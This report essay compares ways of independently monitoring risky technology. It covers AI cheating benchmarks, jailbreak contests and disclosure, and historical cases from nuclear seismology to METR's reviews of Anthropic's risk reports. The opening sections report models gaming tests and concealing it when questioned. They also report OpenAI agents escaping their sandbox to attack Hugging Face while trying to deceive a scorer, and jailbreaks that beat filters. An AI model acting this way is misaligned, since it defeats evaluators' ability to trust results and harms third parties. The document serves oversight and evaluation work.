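The cheating test has 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%. Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. If that comes to 125 runs per model, a score of 0.8% is a single run. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. The tracker's results are therefore precise enough to separate the best models from the worst, but not to rank the leaders reliably. Claude Opus 5 scored 14.1%, which suggests that some newer models cheat less than their predecessors.

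Other testers get different rates because they set different tasks. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), AISI found in July 2026 that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. AISI counted any action outside the task's scope or explicitly forbidden as cheating. The models often did not admit what they had done when the testers questioned them afterwards.

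Contests are badly suited to finding cheating by AI models, because participants look for failures that an attacker can provoke. Yet cheating has already caused harm outside a test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

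Fixed tests also have weaknesses. Gray Swan keeps its questions private so that developers can't train their models on them, but this also means outsiders can't check the questions. The company funds its public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, though it also sells private tests to AI developers. A good result on one test may not carry over to another. Google's newest models cheated more than the leading models, but they were among the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads.

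A fixed set of attacks also goes out of date once developers learn to block them. Gray Swan gets new attacks from its contests. This is probably the best use of a contest, because participants find attacks that the company's staff would not have thought of, and the fixed test then measures how many models are vulnerable to them.

### From a jailbreak to real harm

A successful jailbreak proves that a weakness exists. How much that weakness matters depends on how many people would look for it, how often they could try and what they could do with the model's answer.

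In Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, which tested 24 models, attacks succeeded least often against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra (0.3% of attempts) and most often against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (11.4%). If attempts were independent, 100 attempts on GPT-6.1 Terra would have about a 26% chance of producing at least one success, and 1,000 attempts about a 95% chance.

Real attackers, unlike contestants, risk losing their accounts. If each failed attempt carried a 1% chance of a ban, an attacker who kept trying until they succeeded or were banned would break the same model about 23% of the time. With a 10% chance of a ban, the figure falls to 3%, so consequences matter here as they do for DNA orders. This calculation assumes that bans are final, but banned users can often open new accounts.

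Anthropic lists two further reasons why its public test was easier than real misuse. Contestants could use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was good enough, while a criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out. The company also left its filters unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could update them as soon as it noticed a successful attack.

Attacks that get past a filter can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues took two attacks of the kind that had beaten the older filters and tested their effect on a set of hard science questions. The model's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. This gives some protection against amateurs, who can't recognise a wrong answer, but the gap between the two attacks suggests that a better one might reduce accuracy less.

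Contests can make a model look safer than it is. They usually end after a few days or weeks, and a person who finds a valuable jailbreak may prefer not to report it. Contests also rarely count the legitimate requests that a filter blocks, so a filter that refused everything would win. The prototype that nobody broke in Anthropic's first bounty refused too many harmless questions to be practical. When Hugging Face investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents, the safeguards on American models hindered its work, and according to Axios it used an open-weight Chinese model instead.

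### Safe harbours and shared reports

A contest gives people permission to attack a model for a limited time. Outside a contest, a company's terms of service may forbid the same work, and a researcher who does it anyway could lose access or face a lawsuit. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that companies commit to legal and technical safe harbours. The first would protect good-faith research in the public interest from legal action, provided that the researchers followed established practice for disclosing security flaws. The second would protect the researchers' accounts from closure.

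The proposal's most important condition is that the company should not be the only one to decide whether a researcher acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic had both reserved that decision to their "sole discretion". A researcher whose findings may embarrass the company can't rely on a promise made on those terms.

Companies have good reasons for some limits. An attacker and a researcher look the same until one of them files a report, so if a company promised never to close a researcher's account, attackers could claim to be researchers. A working jailbreak is also a set of instructions for misuse. In biology, even an honest tester who succeeds obtains information the company is trying to withhold. These are strong arguments for vetting biology testers, but hardly for threatening someone who shows that a model gives biased answers. Vetting also shrinks the pool of testers and may exclude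 people with unusual approaches.

The results of Gray Swan's 2025 contest support creating a common system for reporting flaws in AI models. If the same attack works on models from several companies, reporting it to only one leaves the others exposed. The CVE catalogue already partly serves this purpose for software.

By late 2026 companies had adopted parts of these ideas. In March OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety and abuse problems that don't count as ordinary security flaws. But Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. According to Gleave, the companies still dispute how serious a flaw is, set their own timetable for fixing it and don't guarantee that they will act. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these companies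 before release.

The threat of publication puts much less pressure on AI companies to fix jailbreaks than it puts on software makers to fix security flaws. Publishing a jailbreak that unlocks weapons information could do more harm than the company's delay in fixing it, so a responsible tester won't publish, and the company knows this. An independent body that received such reports in confidence and pressed for a fix would restore some of the pressure.

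There has been more progress on disputes about severity. In 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for rating jailbreaks, developed with its Project Glasswing partners. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, proposed its own rating system, modelled on the one that security teams use for software flaws. It rates a jailbreak by how much capability an attacker gains, how widely it works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). A shared scale would make it harder for a company to dismiss a serious report, but it would not set a deadline for fixing the flaw.

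### Flaws that nobody can recall

Anthropic could repair its filters because it runs its models on computers it controls, and every user gets the new version at once. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this, because people who have already downloaded the model keep the flawed version and can leave out any filter the developer adds later. A contest to test an open-weight model is therefore most useful before release, while the developer can still delay the release or change the model.

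Developers may not fix a publicly known flaw in the next version of a model. *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a publicly available jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Testers had exposed the flaw, but no one could make the developer fix it.

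## Independent monitoring compared with official findings

People who enter a jailbreak contest can test the model directly, but outsiders who want to know whether a state is testing bombs, or how much computing power a company has, usually get no access. They rely on evidence they can detect from outside, such as tremors, radiation, new buildings, waste heat, purchases and victims. A small laboratory that grows a pathogen may leave none of these until something goes wrong.

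Monitors can be confident and mistaken, so the best test of their work is whether later evidence confirmed it.

### Seismometers near the Soviet test site

Seismometers can record an underground nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometres away. In August 1985 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev halted Soviet tests and asked the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, partly because it thought small explosions could escape detection and nobody could verify a ban. American officials also suspected that earlier Soviet tests had exceeded 150 kilotons, a limit both countries had agreed to observe.

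On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place three seismic stations around each country's main nuclear test site. According to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), the project was meant to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban and to improve estimates of the size of the tests. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* reports that a team from three American universities had the first station in place in Kazakhstan by 9 July.

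Only the American side of the project was private. In *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (1986), also dated 9 July, the Soviet leadership instructed its foreign ministry to tell Washington that the government supported the agreement. When Soviet nuclear tests resumed in February 1987, the authorities made the Americans switch off their instruments during each one, so the stations never recorded a nuclear test at close range. In September 1987 the two teams instead set off three large chemical explosions to measure the stations' sensitivity and how well the local rock carried seismic waves.

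The accusation of cheating depended partly on the rock under the test sites. Eastern Kazakhstan lies on old, hard rock that weakens seismic waves less than the rock under Nevada does, so the same explosion produces a larger signal. Seismologists commonly relate magnitude *m* to explosive yield *Y*, in kilotons, by *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y* for Nevada and *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y* for the Soviet site. For a Soviet test of magnitude 6.1, the Nevada formula gives about 490 kilotons, which would be a flagrant violation, while the Soviet-site formula gives about 160. American officials allowed for some of this difference, but outside seismologists argued that they allowed too little.

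Russia later published official data on the Soviet tests, which let seismologists check their estimates. In *Historic Soviet nuclear test site offers insights* (2008), the seismologist Paul Richards concluded from the comparisons that monitors today can do "a very good job indeed". His conclusion strongly supports seismic monitoring as a method, though not these three stations in particular.

The project had a limited effect on the test-ban debate. The *Los Angeles Times*, in *It's Encouraging*, noted that Moscow approved the project shortly before the two governments agreed in principle to discuss verification. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for all but the smallest American tests if the Soviet Union also limited its tests, then dropped the measure before that autumn's summit in Reykjavik. In 1988 each government measured a nuclear explosion at the other's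 test site. The NRDC had shown that the Soviet Union would let foreigners put instruments near one of its most secret sites, which weakened the claim that verification was impossible. But the administration also wanted to keep testing its weapons, an objection that better monitoring could not address, and American tests continued until 1992.

### Landmine Monitor

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 forbids its members to use, make or stockpile anti-personnel mines, but it created no inspectorate. Members report on their own compliance and have never sent one of the fact-finding missions the treaty allows. In 1998 the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of charities, set up Landmine Monitor to check compliance independently. Its researchers compare what governments declare with casualty records, press reports, interviews and the findings of clearance teams, and publish the results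 every year. They counted at least 5,757 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 2023, and warned that many casualties go unrecorded.

In 2013 journalists and campaigners reported that government troops in Yemen had laid mines near the capital, Sana'a, in 2011. Yemen admitted that November that it had violated the Mine Ban Treaty. It promised an investigation, but no one is known to have stood trial before the country returned to war. This one admission does not show how many other violations independent researchers have missed, because mines in a closed military zone may hurt nobody who could report them.

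Exposure also works only on governments that want to be seen to comply. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, openly and lawfully decided to leave the treaty, and Landmine Monitor could only record it. Governments also fund much of the Monitor's work, and Stern warned about this kind of dependence on the people being watched.

### Radiation readings after Fukushima

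When reactors melted down at Fukushima in March 2011, Japanese officials had computer forecasts of where the radioactive plume would go but did not publish them promptly. Some people from the town of Namie fled to a district in the plume's path. Volunteers founded Safecast within days of the accident. They built a Geiger counter that logged its position and a reading every few seconds, mounted it on cars and put the data online for anyone to use. They started too late to help people in the first days, but within a few years they had collected tens of millions of readings, many from streets that no official had surveyed.

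In 2017 Mark Coletti and colleagues compared Safecast's readings in Fukushima Prefecture with a US government aerial survey. The two were highly correlated, even though amateurs had assembled Safecast's instruments. The official readings were generally higher, possibly in part because the volunteers measured along roads, and rain washes radioactive caesium off roads more easily than off soil.

A high correlation means that the map correctly shows which places have more radiation than others, but not that each reading is accurate. In April 2011 Japan restricted outdoor play at schools with readings of 3.8 microsieverts an hour or more. If a counter read 30% low, a playground with a true level of 4.5 would show 3.15 and appear to be below the limit. Safecast's data were therefore better for finding hot spots and catching large official errors than for deciding whether a borderline place was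 safe.

### China's missile silos

In June 2021 Decker Eveleth and Jeffrey Lewis, of the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, reported that China was building about 120 missile silos in the desert near Yumen. Eveleth had searched commercial satellite images for the kind of dome that covered silos under construction at a known Chinese training site. A month later Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen, of the Federation of American Scientists, reported a second field near Hami with room for about 110 silos. An analyst at a US Air Force research institute then found a third.

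Some Chinese commentators said that the first field was a wind farm. The Pentagon's report on the Chinese military that November described three silo fields, and in 2025 the Pentagon estimated that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into them. The Pentagon has an interest in stressing the Chinese threat, but it has its own satellites, so its agreement is good evidence that the analysts were right. It had apparently known about the silos already, so the analysts' contribution was to let the public see the evidence.

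The analysts also acknowledged that they could not tell how many of the silos held missiles. An empty silo looks much like a full one from above, and China could have planned to move a few missiles among many silos. An earlier study, led by Phillip Karber at Georgetown University, went much further. In 2011 it used reports about China's military tunnels to suggest that the country might have as many as 3,000 nuclear warheads, when most specialists thought it had a few hundred. The tunnels existed, but their length was weak evidence of how many warheads were inside.

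### The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak

The worst failure of independent monitoring began in April 1979 with an anthrax outbreak that killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected that spores had escaped from a military laboratory in the city, which would have meant that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention, but the convention had no inspectors to investigate.

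In 1980 American officials showed their evidence to Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and a leading opponent of biological weapons. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, Meselson doubted the sources' reliability and expertise because the intelligence came mostly from second-hand accounts by Soviet doctors and included no evidence of intestinal anthrax. An American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk at the time also reported seeing nothing unusual.

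The American government also had a credibility problem. In 1981 it accused communist forces in Asia of using a toxin called "yellow rain". The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'* describes that allegation as widely discredited. In 1988 Pyotr Burgasov, a senior Soviet health official, brought autopsy records and photographs to the United States. Meselson and other scientists judged the tainted-meat explanation plausible.

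They had good reasons to check American claims, but those reasons did not justify trusting Soviet ones. The evidence that persuaded them came from the Soviet government, which was under suspicion and had chosen what to show. According to Brickley's *Matthew Meselson*, Meselson had been asking for permission to investigate in Sverdlovsk since 1979 and did not get it until 1992. Until then, no outside scientist could question the families or examine the bodies.

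In May 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, who had run the Sverdlovsk region for the Communist Party in 1979, admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson's team visited that June and again in August 1993. PBS reports that the KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the researchers had to work out where each victim had been from other sources, including interviews with bereaved families. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had hidden tissue samples and notes from the authorities, and these showed that the victims had inhaled the spores.

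The map of cases settled whether bad meat had caused the outbreak. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), the team's paper in *Science*, reports that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running from the military site to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died farther out along the same line, which matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak. Bad meat could hardly have produced a straight line of sick people and animals downwind of a weapons laboratory, though it might have caused a cluster of cases around one market.

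American officials had therefore been right about the cause, and many of the independent experts had been wrong for years. But the strongest proof came from an independent team, whose leader had doubted the American account and then published the evidence for it. The team got access only after thirteen years and the collapse of the Soviet state, and some Russian officials still say contaminated meat was the cause.

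### How Epoch AI measures a data centre

Training a leading AI model takes many thousands of specialised chips. They use so much electricity that the data centre needs large cooling units outdoors, where satellites can photograph them. Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, estimates a site's computing capacity from images of these units.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the process. Researchers find sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. Cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation help distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. The researchers then count the cooling units and measure their fans, and use data on hundreds of commercial products to estimate how much heat the units can remove. Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so this gives an estimate of the power available for computing, after a correction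 for lights and other equipment:

computing power supply = (capacity of each cooling unit × number of units) ÷ overhead

The researchers estimate how many chips the site can run from its power supply, then convert the total into a common unit, the performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. They check their estimates against building permits and company statements. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, they saw seven cooling towers and estimated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, or about 212 megawatts by the standard conversion.

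Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is a harder case. Cottier and Bye (2026) examined it for the group in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. The table combines their figures with the building-by-building record in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*.

| Step | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Power that the cooling can support | Cooling units on four finished buildings | 286 megawatts |
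| Allowance for empty racks | About 76% of racks in the area reportedly in use | 216 megawatts |
| Buildings already running | Moving fans, water vapour and parked cars at three of the four | 170 megawatts |
| Number of chips | Estimates of Huawei's sales, with four months from sale to use | 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 older 910B |
| Computing capacity | Huawei's performance figures, which put a 910C at 0.76 of an H100 | 81,000 H100-equivalents |

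Satellite images can show whether fans are moving. A satellite typically records different colours at slightly different moments, so only a spinning fan leaves a coloured ghost in the picture.

Each step adds uncertainty, and Cottier and Bye give a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. They put the campus at about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that they rank as the world's largest. Their main conclusion holds even at the top of the range, where the campus would have only about an eighth of that site's capacity. The central estimate depends heavily on the allowance for empty racks, and would rise to about 107,000 if every rack were full.

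### How accurate the estimates are

In the two cases where Epoch AI learned a site's true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exactly right. Its other estimates ranged from 77% to 118% of a reference figure. But Epoch AI had adjusted its model using some of the same reference data, so errors may be larger at new sites. It expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

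They also publish their mistakes. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. An outsider could repeat the calculation from the published formulas, but reading the images takes more skill. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that the published method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images.

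Coverage is a larger problem than accuracy. Epoch AI estimated in December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 79%. Most of the sites in the database are in the United States, and small sites are easy to miss. China's capacity is especially unclear. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, who sell a rival estimate, report in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026) that published estimates of the country's total data-centre capacity differ by a factor of fifteen.

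Cottier and Bye's search found only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. But Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* relays a Bloomberg report that the Chinese developer Z.ai has finished a site several times larger and switched on part of it. The report relies on one unnamed source. The cooling equipment for a 1-gigawatt site would be hard to hide, so satellite images could probably confirm or refute the report if the site's location were known.

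### What a building does not reveal

Images can show a site's computing capacity but reveal very little about its actual use. Epoch AI estimates that average power use is typically 60–80% of capacity. Companies also rent space in one another's buildings and keep the terms secret. Epoch AI labels even Google DeepMind's use of Google's own site "speculative" in its entry for *Google Omaha*.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that public estimates of the computation used to train its models had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published the same day, presented data on how the company's models had improved. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam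 McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training compute as an outsider, had guessed that the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models used 3 × 10^26 FLOP. In a LessWrong discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Nesov accepted that several of them were probably below 10^26, which would make the guess at least three times too high for those models. Nesov also noted that Anthropic had said "most" models, so its largest could still have used more.

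The disclosure does not contradict Epoch AI's figures for data centres, because a site's capacity is not the same as the size of a training run. The Horinger chips have a theoretical peak of about 1.6 × 10^20 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, they would complete 10^26 operations in about 18 days, while Colossus 2 would need little more than a day. Either site's owner could use the rest of the year to serve customers, run experiments or train a much larger model, and overhead images of the building would not show which.

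Outsiders can't check Anthropic's statement either. The company gave up some commercial secrecy to make it, which is some reason to believe it, but the statement also makes Anthropic look more efficient than its rivals. About half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no figure for training computation, and Our World in Data notes that many of these are the newest leading models.

The figure weakens the case for enforcing limits on AI by monitoring large data centres. By the same calculation, a site with 34 megawatts of Huawei's chips could complete 10^26 operations in three months, and Epoch AI says it may miss sites below 100 megawatts. On the LessWrong page, backslashN worried that unmonitored computing might soon be enough to train dangerous models, if it wasn't already. Nesov replied that this depends on how much computation the more dangerous abilities require, which nobody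 outside the companies knows. McCandlish responded by recommending that regulators lower their threshold to 10^25 operations and also consider what a model can do.

Outsiders can also use trade records, which suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. But neither trade records nor satellite images can show how a company trains its models or whether it follows its own safety rules. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the public can't see inside such companies. It gives figures on how Anthropic divides its computing power and describes plans to give independent evaluators access to internal systems. That access would provide much better evidence than satellites can, but the company would have to grant it, as the Soviet government did in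 1986.

### Risks to monitors and limits on images

Collecting open information can be dangerous. Alexander Nikitin, a former Russian naval officer, helped the Norwegian environmental group Bellona document radioactive waste from Russia's Northern Fleet. The security service arrested him for treason in 1996 and held him for ten months. Courts acquitted him, but the case took more than four years. Local witnesses and field researchers often run greater risks than the foreign analysts who publish the results. A wrong identification can also bring suspicion, or even an attack, on an ordinary factory and its staff.

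Revealing a finding also shows those being monitored what to hide. In 1995 American diplomats confronted India with satellite evidence that it was preparing a nuclear test, and India called the test off. It then learned to disguise its preparations, and its tests in May 1998 surprised American intelligence. Independent analysts explain their methods in far more detail than spy agencies do, so they probably face this problem more often.

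Most independent analysts also depend on a few companies for their images. Epoch AI buys images from suppliers such as Vantor and Airbus. It also uses free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, but one pixel of these covers about as much ground as 1,100 pixels of a good commercial image, so they can show a new roof but not the fans on it. Governments can restrict the commercial supply. In 2001 the American government bought exclusive rights to one company's images of Afghanistan during the war. In March 2025 the American government temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial images that Washington had been paying for.

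### Who acts on a finding

Landmine Monitor measures governments against a treaty, and other members can demand an explanation at the meetings that receive its reports. The analysts who found the Chinese missile silos could not cite a violation, because no treaty limits how many silos China may build. Their findings mainly strengthened the case in Washington for modernising American nuclear weapons, while China went on building. People who read Safecast's radiation measurements could act on them directly, by avoiding a contaminated path or asking the town to clean it.

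Epoch AI's estimates inform arguments about export controls on chips and about the race between the United States and China. However, no international agreement limits the size of a data centre, so no authority would have grounds to close one even if the estimates were perfect.

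## Case reports on review by citizens and civil society

People who review a project before it goes ahead usually depend on someone else for their power or their information, unlike satellite analysts, who can photograph a building without permission. A few reviewers can stop the work, others can see private records but only give advice, and many can see only published documents.

### The citizens' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts

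In 1976, a year after the Asilomar conference, Harvard University planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA research. The plan divided Harvard's biologists, a local newspaper took up the story, and the city council held public hearings. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* describes the first hearing, on 23 June, at which professors from Harvard and MIT testified. Two weeks later the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the moratorium covered experiments that the new NIH guidelines assigned to P3 or P4 laboratories, the two most secure of four types. The council called it a "good faith" moratorium and relied on the universities to comply.

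The council also asked for a review board. Some people wanted a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but the Cambridge City Manager (1976) rejected this in a letter to the council because it would have set the members against one another. According to Cambridge Day, the seven residents who served included a nun who worked as a hospital nurse, a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company, a scholar of urban development and a physician. None had experience of biological research. They met twice a week for four months and ran the proceedings like a jury trial, hearing scientists from both sides.

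The board's members agreed that the research should go ahead in P3 laboratories, under the NIH guidelines and some extra conditions. The city required safety training for laboratory workers, gave technicians a place on the committees that oversaw them, and banned P4 work. Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that Mayor Alfred Vellucci proposed a complete ban in February 1977, lost, and then joined the other eight councillors in voting the board's proposals into law.

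The board could only make recommendations, and the council held the veto. But both supporters and opponents of the research respected the board's judgement. The Harvard Crimson reported praise from George Wald, a Nobel laureate who opposed the research, and from Matthew Meselson, who supported it. This is good evidence that lay people can master a technical dispute in a few months. It is less clear that the city needed them to do so, since they largely endorsed what NIH had already decided. Their main contribution was probably to extend the reach of NIH's rules, because the city's law also bound private companies, which NIH could only ask to comply.

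Seven months passed between the vote for a moratorium and the new law, although The Harvard Crimson put the delay at nine. Harvard was still building its laboratory, so it probably lost less time than that. Some researchers did not wait, and the molecular biologist Tom Maniatis took his gene-cloning work elsewhere. A permanent Cambridge Biohazards Committee then took over oversight. In December 1977, three members of the original board advised the committee to begin with a broad review of the research (Dahl, 1977, *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals*).

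Local regulation did not drive research out of Cambridge, although its opponents had predicted that it would. Biogen, which the Harvard biologist Walter Gilbert had helped to found, opened laboratories there in the early 1980s, and the city now has one of the world's densest clusters of biotechnology companies. The presence of Harvard and MIT explains most of that, and it would be hard to justify crediting the board.

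### Biosafety committees

The NIH guidelines require every institution that takes NIH money for recombinant DNA research to have a smaller version of this arrangement, called an institutional biosafety committee (IBC). The committee has at least five members, and at least two must come from outside the institution to represent the community. A researcher tells the committee which organism and DNA the experiment will use and what precautions the laboratory will take. The committee can approve the plan, ask for changes or reject it. For riskier experiments, the researcher must wait for approval before starting. An institution that ignores the guidelines can lose its NIH funding.

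On paper, institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) have a strong veto. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a group that campaigned against biological weapons, checked how they worked in practice by asking several hundred of them for the minutes of their meetings. Many refused or sent heavily censored records, and some had hardly ever met. The group opposed the expansion of American biodefence laboratories, so it had a motive to look for failures. Minutes are also an imperfect guide to how carefully a committee thinks, but the committees that hardly ever met can't have reviewed much.

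The Sunshine Project's requests for records had more effect at Texas A&M University. A laboratory worker there caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, in 2006, and the university did not report the infection to federal authorities as the law required. The group exposed the case in 2007. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention then suspended the university's research on dangerous pathogens, and in 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million. An outside group with no legal power had revealed an infection that the internal committee had not, but a regulator had to act on it. Since June 2025, NIH has required institutions to post their committees' minutes online, which should make this kind of checking much easier.

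Institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) mostly judge whether a laboratory can contain an experiment, rather than whether anyone should do it. In 2022 researchers at Boston University combined the spike protein of the omicron variant with an earlier strain of the covid virus. The university's IBC and the city's public health commission had both approved the work. After newspapers reported it, an official at the NIH institute that funds much of the laboratory's research complained that nobody had told the institute about the experiment, and the university replied that it had not needed to. The local reviewers had followed the rules, but the rules barely covered the question in dispute.

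### SCoPEx and Make Sunsets

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. It is only arguably a dual-use technology. A 1977 treaty bans the hostile use of environmental modification, but critics worry mainly about side effects, conflict over who controls the climate and a weaker incentive to cut emissions. As with dangerous biology, however, a single actor could impose the consequences on everyone else.

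The Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) was a Harvard plan to release at most a couple of kilograms of mineral dust from a balloon about 20 kilometres up and measure how the dust behaved. No law required a review of the experiment's wider implications, so Harvard appointed an independent advisory committee in 2019. The committee could recommend that the researchers stop but could not require them to.

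The first flight, planned for 2021 near Kiruna in northern Sweden, would have tested the balloon and its equipment without releasing any dust. Kiruna is in the homeland of the Saami, an Indigenous people, and nobody had consulted them. In February, according to the campaign site Geoengineering Monitor, the Saami Council and Swedish environmental groups wrote to the advisory committee that there was no acceptable reason to allow the project in Sweden or anywhere else. According to *Dimming the midnight sun?* (2023), they also addressed the letter to the Swedish government and the Swedish Space Corporation, which was to launch the balloon. The corporation withdrew. The committee recommended postponing the flight until the researchers had talked to people in Sweden, and the flight never took place.

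The Saami Council's *Annual Report 2021* lists stopping SCoPEx among the year's main achievements. The timing strongly supports this claim with respect to the flight, but Harvard did not end the project itself until March 2024, a decision the Saami Council welcomed. By then, one of the two lead scientists had moved to another university, and the other said he wanted to pursue different research. Three years of being unable to fly may have contributed to both changes.

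In 2022 Luke Iseman, founder of the American start-up Make Sunsets, launched two weather balloons in Mexico that carried a few grams of sulphur dioxide, a gas that forms reflective particles. He had no outside review, no permission from the Mexican government and no instruments to show whether the gas reached the stratosphere. The company later began selling "cooling credits". Mexico announced in January 2023 that it would prohibit such experiments. Make Sunsets continued in the United States, where in April 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency demanded information about its launches.

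The SCoPEx review stopped scientists from making a flight that would have released nothing and whose measurements they would have published, while Make Sunsets, a company that released gas and measured very little, carried on. The amounts were trivial in both cases, but this is the problem that the unilateralist's curse describes. Advisory review only restrains people who want approval. Defenders of the SCoPEx committee can fairly reply that it was never meant to police start-ups, and that its example made it easier to see what Make Sunsets had left out. Only governments could act against Make Sunsets, and they have been slow to do so.

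### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Some AI companies now let outsiders read confidential material. METR, an American non-profit that tests leading AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports on its own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on misalignment, the danger that a model will act on aims its developers did not intend. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". The company had also disclosed an eleven-month gap, unnoticed at the time, in one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse.

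Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR in October. They based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described it as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments.

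The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic damage. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. A model's limited abilities protect people only until the next model is more capable. Seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have concluded.

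METR had been blunter in May, when it reviewed an earlier section on whether AI could automate research and development. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small and badly framed to support its conclusion, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests. Anthropic prepared a revised version of the section in response, so the outside review clearly improved the document, though not the model.

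On 15 October Anthropic announced a much closer arrangement with METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) promises METR "employee-like access" and says that METR will publish its findings. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with its equipment and internal tools, but that Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive material.

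The first results came out on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. The companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR had secured the right to say when evidence had been redacted and whether this affected the conclusions.

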